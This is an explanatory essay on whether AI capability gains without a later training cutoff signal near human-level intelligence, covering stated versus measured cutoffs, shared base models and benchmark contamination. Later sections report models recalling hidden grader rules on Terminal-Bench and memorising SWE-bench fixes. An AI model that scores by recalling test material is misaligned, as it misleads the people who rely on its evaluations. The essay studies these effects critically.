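# Do AI capability gains without new training data mean human-level intelligence is near?

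## The argument and how language models are trained

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece after training on a very large collection of writing. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. Like all such models, GPT-4 has a knowledge cutoff, the date before which nearly all its training text was written, so it has little or no knowledge of later events. OpenAI gave the cutoff as September 2021. GPT-3.5, the company's previous leading model, had the same cutoff but was far less capable. On a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take before they can practise, OpenAI placed GPT-4 in the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%.

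Some later releases have followed the same pattern, with a large gain in ability and almost no change in the training cutoff. Some people conclude that the gain cannot have come from data, so it must be a gain in intelligence itself, and human-level intelligence must be close. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how companies build these models. The GPT-4 case is a useful place to start because OpenAI published scores for both models side by side, and an outside researcher has since rechecked the most famous score.

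### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo have nearly the same training cutoff. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the "vast majority" of the text from GPT-4's first and broadest stage of training ends in September 2021, though a footnote mentions a small amount of newer data. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page gives that model's cutoff as 1 September 2021. A copy of OpenAI's *Models* page from 26 February 2024 lists both gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo as "Up to Sep 2021".

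GPT-3.5 was a family of models, however, and in an older help article OpenAI dated the training data of two early members, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002, to June 2021. For the exam comparison OpenAI used "a standard ChatGPT snapshot" without saying which, so a difference of a few months is possible. Stated cutoffs may also be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-4* page now gives a cutoff of 1 December 2023, but the only dated versions on that page are from March and June 2023, so the cutoff is presumably a mistake.

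The exam result needs more correction than the cutoff does. OpenAI reported bar exam scores of 298 out of 400 for GPT-4 and 213 for GPT-3.5. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no documented source for the percentile OpenAI gave for GPT-4's score. The score is near the 90th percentile for the February Illinois exam, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower than candidates overall. Martínez placed GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile among July candidates, the 62nd among first-time candidates, and the 45th among those who passed.

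He also had doubts about the essays, which make up half the marks. The graders were lawyers, but the original evaluation reported no formal rubric and no training in bar grading, and it compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland whose own scores are unclear. He could replicate the result for the multiple-choice half. By the same method, GPT-3.5 scored at the 1st or 2nd percentile among July candidates and first-time takers. So the 90th-percentile estimate for GPT-4 is too high, but its improvement over GPT-3.5 is still very large.

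No other exam in OpenAI's set showed a rise as big as the bar exam's, and on some there was no rise at all.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law school admission | 149 | 163 |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
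| MMLU, multiple choice in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM-8K, grade-school mathematics | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval, short Python programs | 48.1% | 67.0% |

On the AMC 10, GPT-4 scored 36 when OpenAI withheld the images, the same as GPT-3.5. The last three rows are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023)* page lists that model at 106 and the original GPT-4 at 122. The best score on the index has since reached 173.

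OpenAI checked GPT-4's exam results for contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training text, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and counted the question as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training text. It then rescored each exam without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores. A minority of the exam questions were contaminated, none of them from the bar exam, and the overall effect on scores was very small.

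The check has limitations, some of which OpenAI lists itself. It can miss slightly reworded questions, and nobody checked the data from the later, human-feedback stage of training. OpenAI also deliberately included some of GSM-8K's practice questions in GPT-4's training text, along with some from another mathematics benchmark called MATH. It advised readers to treat the 92% on GSM-8K as something between the score of a model that had not trained for the test and the score of one that had.

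OpenAI also tested how much the human-feedback stage had contributed. In this stage, people judge a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice exams before this stage and 74.0% after it, though scores on some individual exams changed much more (AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, and a chemistry olympiad paper rose from 51.7% to 63.3%). OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability at exams came mainly from the first stage. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell true statements from popular falsehoods, was an exception. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on it before the human-feedback training, which then improved GPT-4's score a lot.

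That suggests most of the gain came from the first stage of training, but it doesn't explain why. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, the amount of computation used to train it and how the dataset was put together, so outsiders could not tell which changes to that stage had produced a much better model.

### The inference in five premises

The following argument reconstructs the reaction described above, which is a common line of thought. No single author is responsible for the argument's wording.

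1. The knowledge cutoff did not move.
2. So the training data did not change.
3. Ability rose a great deal.
4. So the gain lies in intelligence and not in data.
5. Gains of this kind can continue without new data.

The conclusion is that human-level intelligence, roughly the ability to do or learn the range of intellectual work that people do, is near.

Premises 1 and 3 are observations that hold up reasonably well for GPT-4. Premise 2 uses a date as if it described a dataset. Premise 4 depends on premise 2 and on the assumption that gains can come only from data or intelligence. Premise 5 is a forecast based on a past improvement. Even if all five premises were true, concluding that human-level intelligence is near would also require estimates of how far there is to go and how quickly the gains arrive.

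The argument appeals partly because it seems to answer a familiar doubt about language models. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, an online essay about large language models (LLMs), describes critics who think that the models' apparent reasoning is shallow and that people impressed by it have trouble grasping how vast the training data are. If the critics are right, the essay argues, forecasts that ever larger models will lead straight to artificial general intelligence deserve much more scepticism, because substantial breakthroughs would have to come first. The essay concludes that newer research has weakened the critics' best evidence. A model that improved without new data would seem to answer them even more directly, because if its abilities came entirely from the data, the same data should produce the same model.

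### From text to a finished model

Whether that last sentence is true depends on what happens between collecting the text and releasing the product. Developers usually divide this work into pretraining, mid-training and post-training. Using the finished model then has its own costs and effects.

A model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) it uses to calculate a probability for each possible next token from the tokens so far. Pretraining begins with weights that are more or less random. The developer's software takes a passage of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this with more passages,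 covering trillions of tokens for a large present-day model.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared this to a closed-book test of reciting arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words, in a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Karpathy also described demonstrations of thinking as "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. If he is right, premise 4's clean split between data and intelligence is hard to maintain, because a model picks up both from the same sentences.

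The measure of success in pretraining is the loss, the average surprise of the model at the text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that always gave it a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69.

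The other ingredient besides text is compute, the amount of calculation, which developers count in arithmetic operations. Training compute grows with the number of weights and with the number of tokens that the model works through, including tokens that it has already met. Loss falls as compute rises, and it does so regularly enough to predict. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

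to small models, where $C$ is training compute, $b$ is negative and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. None of the small models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve still predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. From models with at most a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of HumanEval. Some of the improvement was therefore foreseeable, to OpenAI at least, from the amount of compute that it was about to spend. There is no separate term for data in the formula, though, and developers usually enlarge the model and the text together, so nobody can read off the curve how much each contributed.

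Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. This makes it a clumsy assistant, but it already has most of the knowledge that models built on it will use. A company may build several released models on the same base model.

In mid-training, the developer continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective set of text, such as good mathematical writing, code, long documents or newer material. This usually takes a fraction of the compute used in pretraining. The developer can also use this stage to move a model's training cutoff without changing the base model. In January 2025, OpenAI extended the cutoff of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, from November 2023 to June 2024 and kept the name, according to release notes quoted in Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025). Mid-training would be an obvious way to do this,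 but the quoted notes do not describe the method.

Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers, and the human-feedback training already described. The data are example conversations, people's preferences between answers, and tasks. OpenAI described GPT-4's post-training dataset as vastly smaller than its pretraining dataset.

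Since then, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has become another important kind of post-training. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of the attempts that succeeded. The model learns from its own attempts, so no person has to write out a solution, but generating the attempts takes compute.

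Once training ends, a model's weights and training-data cutoff stay fixed, but its scores can still change. More inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer, allows longer reasoning or repeated attempts. In its test on programming contests, for example, OpenAI gave GPT-4 ten attempts at each problem. The prompt also affects scores. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, and it got 70.9% right when simply told to answer the question and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples, a set format and a note that this was the bar exam. He estimated that these scores would place it at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among candidates who had passed.

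### Other explanations for a gain

Each of these stages can produce a gain without changing the cutoff, so there are alternatives to premise 4. The developer may have got more out of the same text by using a larger model, more compute or a better training method. It may have added new data in post-training without moving the cutoff, since mathematics problems and coding tasks need not contain recent information. The higher score may come from better elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through training, prompting, tools or extra attempts. Or the test may overstate the new model's ability, because its questions leaked into the training data or because the developer trained for tests of that type. Several of these explanations may apply to the same release.

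## What an unchanged knowledge cutoff shows about the training data

The first step of the argument is that the training data did not change because the knowledge cutoff did not move. But "cutoff" can mean the date a developer states, the date up to which a model actually knows about events, or the date of the newest data of any kind used in training. The step holds only if these dates agree and if a cutoff date can also describe data that have no useful date, such as mathematics problems.

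The AI company Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it released in October 2025, has reliable knowledge up to February 2025 and training data up to July 2025, five months later. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared those dates with their own measurement. They assembled 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, each about a financial fact that first became public around that month. They plotted a model's accuracy by month and looked for the first month when it had fallen to its later, lower level.

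For Haiku 4.5 that month was February 2025. The estimate is rough. The model was already weak on these questions, getting 37% right for January 2025 when guessing would give 25%, and redrawing the questions at random gave dates from July 2024 to April 2025. Even April 2025 is three months before the end of the training data.

The dates for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, are also inconsistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Li and colleagues found that accuracy reached its lower level in June, and they cite an OpenAI disclosure that some of the training data were from as late as 6 August, four weeks before the release. The June result is only one month later than the stated cutoff implies, since a model that knew everything up to the end of April would reach the lower level in May. But anyone who took the stated cutoff as the end of the training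 data would miss more than three months of it.

### Measuring what a model knows

The first careful study of the difference between stated and actual cutoffs was on models whose training data outsiders could inspect. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated what they call an effective cutoff, which is a date for one source of text and not for the whole model. For Wikipedia, they took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the loss $L$ in another form,

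$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L},$$

so a low value means that the text surprises the model very little. Editors keep changing an article's wording, and the least surprising version is probably the closest to what the model met in training. Cheng and colleagues averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

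The effective cutoff sometimes matched the documentation. Three older models, Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, trained only on a collection called the Pile, which contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity dropped noticeably on article versions from around that month. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from the middle of 2019. FalconRW's developers used web pages from as late as February 2023 and removed everything from wikipedia.org, but the model still had a clear effective cutoff for Wikipedia, around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles.

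To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for old versions of the articles. Many of them came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. It publishes new collections regularly, but a collection from 2023 contains many pages as they were years earlier. Developers try to delete duplicates, but their software missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

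This matters for premise 2 because it shows that a stated cutoff is only loosely tied to a dataset's contents. A new crawl that moves the stated cutoff can also bring in a lot of old text, and a developer can add any amount of old text without changing the stated cutoff. Two models with the same cutoff may therefore have trained on very different mixtures.

The perplexity method needs the probabilities that a model gives to each token, so Cheng and colleagues left closed commercial models out of their main results. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLMLagBench* by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 whose answers nobody could have known beforehand. Another model scored each response from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and an algorithm found the dates at which the average score shifted.

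For GPT-4o, the stated cutoff and the measured drop were both in October 2023. For gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the stated cutoff was July 2024, ten months after the measured cutoff of September 2023. When asked, the model gave its cutoff as September 2021, which matches neither date. A later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older model in the comparison with GPT-4, had one drop in September 2021, OpenAI's stated cutoff, and another in April 2022, so it may have had some knowledge of the months in between.

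Many models had two drops like this. Claude Sonnet 4, for which Anthropic gives a cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main pretraining text may have ended in early 2023, and that Anthropic then added a limited amount of newer text. That is possible, but in their results at least twelve models from nine companies had their first drop in February 2023. These companies did not all build on one base model, so the cause is more likely to be something the models had in common, such as the public web at that time or the mix of questions in the test.

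### Death dates and shared base models

Premise 2 would be partly right if the old and new models had the same base model, because they would then share their pretraining text. Companies seldom say whether two models share a base, so outsiders have looked for signs of it in the models' answers. In January 2026, AI researcher Daniel Paleka published results from a simple probe, and a writer with the username bhalstead later used the same idea on OpenAI's releases up to GPT-5.5. The experimenter asks a model when various people died and plots the share of correct answers by month of death.

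Models learn few facts of this kind from post-training on conversations and coding tasks. They learn most of them from next-token training, and accuracy for any given month depends on which pages the developer collected, how it filtered them and how often the model was trained on them. Accuracy therefore varies irregularly from month to month. It would probably peak and dip in different months for two separate pretraining runs, so if two models have the same dips, it is reasonable to suspect that they share a base model.

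GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had similar curves, with a dip for deaths in late 2023. GPT-5.2 did not have that dip. Its accuracy was about half that of GPT-5.1, and it did especially badly on deaths between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Paleka guessed that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 used GPT-4o's base model or dataset with some newer text added, and that GPT-5.2 was something different. In bhalstead's results, GPT-5.5 also looked like a new base model, but GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were hard to place.

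One objection is that the plots counted "I don't know" as a failure, so OpenAI could have lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by training it to guess less often. Paleka plotted how often each model offered a date and did not find the large fall for GPT-5.2 that this explanation requires. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully remove it, because models can also differ in how they answer when they are unsure. One may invent a plausible date, while another stays close to what it learned in training. A model that answers as if it were 2024 may deny that someone died in 2025 even if the news was in its training data. Its low score would then come from poor elicitation.

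The right-hand end of the curve is also hard to interpret. People go on writing about a death for years, so there is less text about recent deaths than about older ones, and any model's accuracy tends to decline gradually before its cutoff. A similar decline in two models is therefore weak evidence that they share an origin. Newer text added in mid-training can also change the later part of the curve, so two models with the same base can have different curves. Separate pretraining runs on much the same stored text could also produce similar curves.

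The best evidence from the probe is therefore a shared irregularity in months well before either model's cutoff, like the dip in late 2023. But many companies' models had a drop in February 2023, which suggests that a shared irregularity can also come from the questions or the web. Running the same list of names on other companies' models would help show whether only OpenAI's models have the late-2023 dip.

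### OpenAI's releases since GPT-4o

OpenAI's models are the usual example, partly because the company's stated cutoffs changed little for a long time. The last column below gives the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5, which mark the start and end of the period that has attracted the most attention.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | October 2023 | 128.8 |
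| o1 | December 2024 | October 2023 | |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | October 2023 | |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | June 2024 | |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | June 2024 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | September 2024 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | September 2024 | |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | December 2025 to early 2026 | August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | |
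| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | |

(Epoch AI's scores shift a little between editions of the index, so it is safer to compare these two with each other than with scores from elsewhere.)

Premise 1 is true of some runs of models in this table. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini have the same cutoff, as do GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the index rose by 21 points while the cutoff moved by about a year. But the premise is not true of OpenAI's recent flagships as a group. GPT-6 Astra came out ten months after GPT-5.1, and its stated cutoff is 19 months later. Astra was released about four months after its cutoff, compared with more than a year for GPT-5.1. Newer text is therefore one possible reason that Astra is better than GPT-5.1.

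OpenAI has confirmed very little about which of these models share a base. The clearest statement came from OpenAI's Michelle Pokrass, who said in a 2025 podcast that the company made the standard-sized GPT-4.1 by changing the mid-training and post-training of an older pretrained model. She did not name the older model, but GPT-4o is the obvious candidate, and some experimental evidence supports this. Researchers have found that when one model has a preference for a particular animal, training a second model on nothing but numbers generated by the first can give it the same preference. This tends to work when the two models started from the same weights, and it worked between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

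The rest is inference or unconfirmed reporting. The boldest claims come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI chips and data centres. In November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o. OpenAI could still have had runs that failed or that it never released widely. Six weeks later, Kourabi and Patel (2026) went further in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They wrote, without saying how they knew, that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, so 18 months of gains had come from post-training and reinforcement learning alone.

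Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 is compatible with this, though it does not settle which base model OpenAI used. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes GPT-5 as the result of a push to scale up post-training. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, was larger, and Epoch AI argues that post-training a model of that size would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments.

Outsiders without such reporting have had to work from cutoffs and prices, and their record is mixed. *What is o3's base model?*, an online post from early 2025, inferred that o3 used GPT-4o because o3-mini had the same cutoff as GPT-4o and o1. Two objections were that the small models might have their own base models and that the full o3 might have a later cutoff, which one reader said would be convincing evidence against GPT-4o. When OpenAI released o3, it did have a later cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025)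 lists the same change in the small models, from October 2023 for o3-mini to June 2024 for o4-mini.

By that reader's test, o3 could not have come from GPT-4o, yet Kourabi and Patel say that it did. GPT-4.1 shows that a model built on old pretraining can have a later cutoff. Part of the disagreement is over what "base model" means. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tries to work out which models were built from which, and concludes that the released o3 was a version of GPT-4.1. It treats a model that has had more pretraining on newer web text as effectively a new base model. If "base model" instead means the model as it stood after the original pretraining, o3 could descend from both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o's base.

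The same group's guess about GPT-5 has held up less well, because it does not fit Epoch AI's account or SemiAnalysis's. The group expected GPT-5 to be GPT-4.5, or a new model of similar size, with a lot of post-training. Cutoffs and prices can rule out some explanations of which model was built from which, but many others remain possible.

Whether GPT-5.2 has a new base model is still disputed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (11 December 2025) presents it as the company's most capable series for professional work. People who think the base model is new point out that the stated cutoff is 11 months later than GPT-5.1's, that the price per token rose by 40%, and that the death-date curve changed shape. They also argue that OpenAI would have wanted to test a new design on a smaller model before building GPT-5.5. But many people who follow OpenAI had understood from leaks that GPT-5.5 was the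 first new base model since GPT-4o. Kourabi and Patel, writing a month after GPT-5.2 came out, attributed the whole GPT-5 series to GPT-4o's base model, though they also said that OpenAI had by then fixed its problems with pretraining.

A later cutoff could come from mid-training, and a higher price could have many causes, so neither is strong evidence of a new base model. The missing dip in late 2023 is harder to explain with an old base model, because training on newer text should mostly affect results for newer months. A new base model therefore seems somewhat more likely than not for GPT-5.2. Later releases up to GPT-5.4 had the same stated cutoff and probably the same base, and GPT-5.4 was noticeably stronger than GPT-5.2. These releases are the most recent case in OpenAI's series that fits premise 1 well, and outsiders mostly credit the gain to additional reinforcement learning.

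### New data that leaves the cutoff alone

Even if two models share a base model and a stated knowledge cutoff, the newer one may have trained on a lot of text that the older one didn't, because additional text changes the cutoff only if it covers more recent events.

Reasoning problems are the simplest example. Someone who writes a new geometry problem in 2026, with a full solution, has made new training data, but a reader in 1926 could have understood all of it. A model can train on a million such problems without gaining any information about who won last year's elections. The same goes for synthetic text, which a model writes for use in training. If a developer has a model rewrite old textbooks as worked exercises, the exercises are new but their facts are as old as the textbooks. A publisher's licensed back catalogue may never have been on the open web, so it can also add a lot of unfamiliar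 text, all of it from before the cutoff.

Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are new in the same sense. Kourabi and Patel say that most of them "must be constructed from scratch", since no existing collection supplies these tasks the way the internet supplied data for pretraining. Specialist companies build imitation websites for models to practise on, often for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. AI companies also keep records of the models' attempts and use them in later training, including mid-training. A record of a model ordering dinner on an imitation delivery site is new next-token training data, but it would not help a model answer questions about recent news.

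The measurements described above would not detect any of this, because questions about deaths, news and share prices test for dated facts, and the perplexity method looks for versions of particular articles. AI Futures Project doubts that post-training can move a cutoff at all. If that is right, a developer that spent a year improving a model through post-training would release it with the old cutoff, however much new data the post-training used.

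An unchanged cutoff still makes it unlikely that the developer added a large body of recent general text, so a gain in ability probably did not come from fresher knowledge of the world. It also makes a shared base model more likely, especially if the prices and the death-date curves match too. But Premise 2 requires that nothing important changed anywhere in the training data, and for OpenAI's models, the reporting on practice tasks suggests that a great deal did. The cutoff alone therefore gives almost no reason to credit a gain to "intelligence" rather than data, even for models like GPT-5.4, whose cutoff did not change.

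## Test questions in the training data and training aimed at the test

Premise 3 is that ability rose a great deal, but people infer this from a rise in test scores. Scores can rise faster than ability when information about a test reaches the model during development, and an unchanged training-data cutoff does little to prevent that.

A model can become fitted to a particular test in four main ways. The training text may include the test's questions, with or without answers. It may include paraphrases of the questions, or solutions and discussions of them. The developer may train the model on the test's kind of task, such as multiple-choice questions, without using the test's questions. Or the developer may build several versions of the model and keep the one that scores best on the test.

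Choosing the version of a model with the best test score can inflate the result even if no version has trained on anything related to the test. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on 100 questions, and each version independently has a 50% chance of getting each question right. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, but would average only 50% on new questions. Real versions of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so the effect is usually smaller. Developers also use benchmarks to choose training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) note in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pretraining text by comparing benchmark results.

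If a question first appeared after all of a model's training had ended, the training data cannot contain the question or its solution, and nobody can have used it to choose between versions of the model. The developer may still have trained the model on thousands of similar questions. The relevant date is the end of all training, not the stated cutoff. Tests older than the cutoff, including most of the famous ones, may have been in the training data or used to choose between versions.

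If two models were pretrained on the same text, as when they share a base model, any test question that leaked into that text was available to both, so the leak alone does not explain why the newer model does better. But post-training can add new leaks, and a larger model may memorise more of the same text.

### Leaked questions and close copies

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simple way to detect leaked questions. The researchers gave four base models some solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let each model keep writing after its answer. They counted a leak only when the model wrote another question from the same test that wasn't in the prompt, along with its reference answer.

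ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the HumanEval programming problems this way, including a typo in one of them. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points. This correction can understate a model's ability, because the model may be able to solve questions it has also memorised. Still, the results show that leakage can differ greatly between models released at about the same time.

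How much a model recalls of a test can also differ between the model and its predecessor. Terminal-Bench sets tasks on a computer's command line and grades them with tests that the model does not see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, listed all four ranges from the hidden test. While working normally, it stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, so some may be mistaken, but recall could well explain part of the newer model's advantage on this test.

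String matching, which OpenAI used to check GPT-4, misses reworded questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public post-training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded copies of benchmark questions. They then fine-tuned models on such copies. Scores rose even on questions from the same benchmark that the models had not trained on. At realistic rates of contamination, the rise was about as large as with exact copies. Scores on related benchmarks did not rise in the same way.

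OpenAI corrected GPT-4's exam scores by removing questions that had leaked into the training data. If leaked questions can also raise scores on the rest of a test, this correction does not remove their whole effect.

### Practice on the same kind of task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the kind of task a test uses as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They asked how much of newer models' apparent progress it explains. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it. From about then, developers' reports began to mention exam-style material in pretraining. The researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

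$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is its pretraining compute, $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $c_e$ is the point on the compute scale where accuracy starts to rise above guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. So $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage over older models that used the same compute. This advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

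The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank by more than 90%, to about half a point on each test, and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the practice than newer ones, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

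Changing the format of the questions had a similar effect. Researchers often score the ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag tests by checking to which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no real advantage when scored that way, but they led by 11 or 12 points when the researchers listed the possible answers and asked the model to pick one. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead shrank from 7 points to less than 1. If newer models had just memorised the questions, their lead should not have depended so much on the format. Most of their advantage on MMLU came from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than greater knowledge.

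GSM8K is different because a model that practises on 600,000 mathematics problems may get better at mathematics, so the gain is probably real but narrower than it looks. The study also compares models at equal pretraining compute, so it is not evidence against gains from larger training runs, and its models are much weaker than GPT-5. Still, people are tempted to credit gains made without extra compute to intelligence, and in this study almost all of those gains came from practice.

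### Rewriting the questions

Researchers can also write new questions and check whether models score as well on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, with similar numbers of steps and answers of similar size. Other people asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models, including GPT-4, did about equally well on both sets. That is reassuring about GPT-4's score on GSM8K, despite the practice questions in its training text. But practice on that style of problem could still have raised its scores on both sets, since the new problems have the same style.

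Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 6% lower on them but still got more than half right.

GSM8K is now too easy to separate the best models. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, on harder problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a template, a program to choose new values for it, and a program to calculate the answer. A rewritten problem has different numbers and often different wording, but needs the same calculation as the original. Experts checked all 220 rewritten competition problems and accepted every one.

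| Test | Original questions | Rewritten questions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

The AIME is an American school mathematics contest whose problems circulate widely online. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard but much less well known. All 16 models did worse on the rewritten AIME problems from both years. Scores on Beyond-AIME did not fall, as they should have if rewriting made hard problems harder. The drop was twice as large for the AIME that had been public a year longer, although the researchers had changed the two sets by similar amounts. The models' familiarity with the original problems is the best explanation, but each AIME set has only 30 problems. Contest authors also choose convenient numbers, so less convenient numbers in the rewritten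 problems may account for some of the difference.

Inflated scores undermine premise 3 only if they favour the newer model. If the old and new models both gain 14 points from familiarity, the difference between them is still accurate. In this study the effect varied a lot. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points on AIME 2024, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. Still, the overall rankings on the original and rewritten problems were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.81. A lead of a few points on the AIME is therefore weak evidence of greater ability, but familiarity is unlikely to explain a very large lead.

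### The SWE-bench audits

Grading on programming tests is also often wrong. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the project's code, and hidden tests check its changes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details, such as a function name, that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

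That comes to about 82 of the 500 tasks. If the flawed tasks were impossible and the rest were sound, a model that hadn't memorized the original fixes could score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement without memorization.

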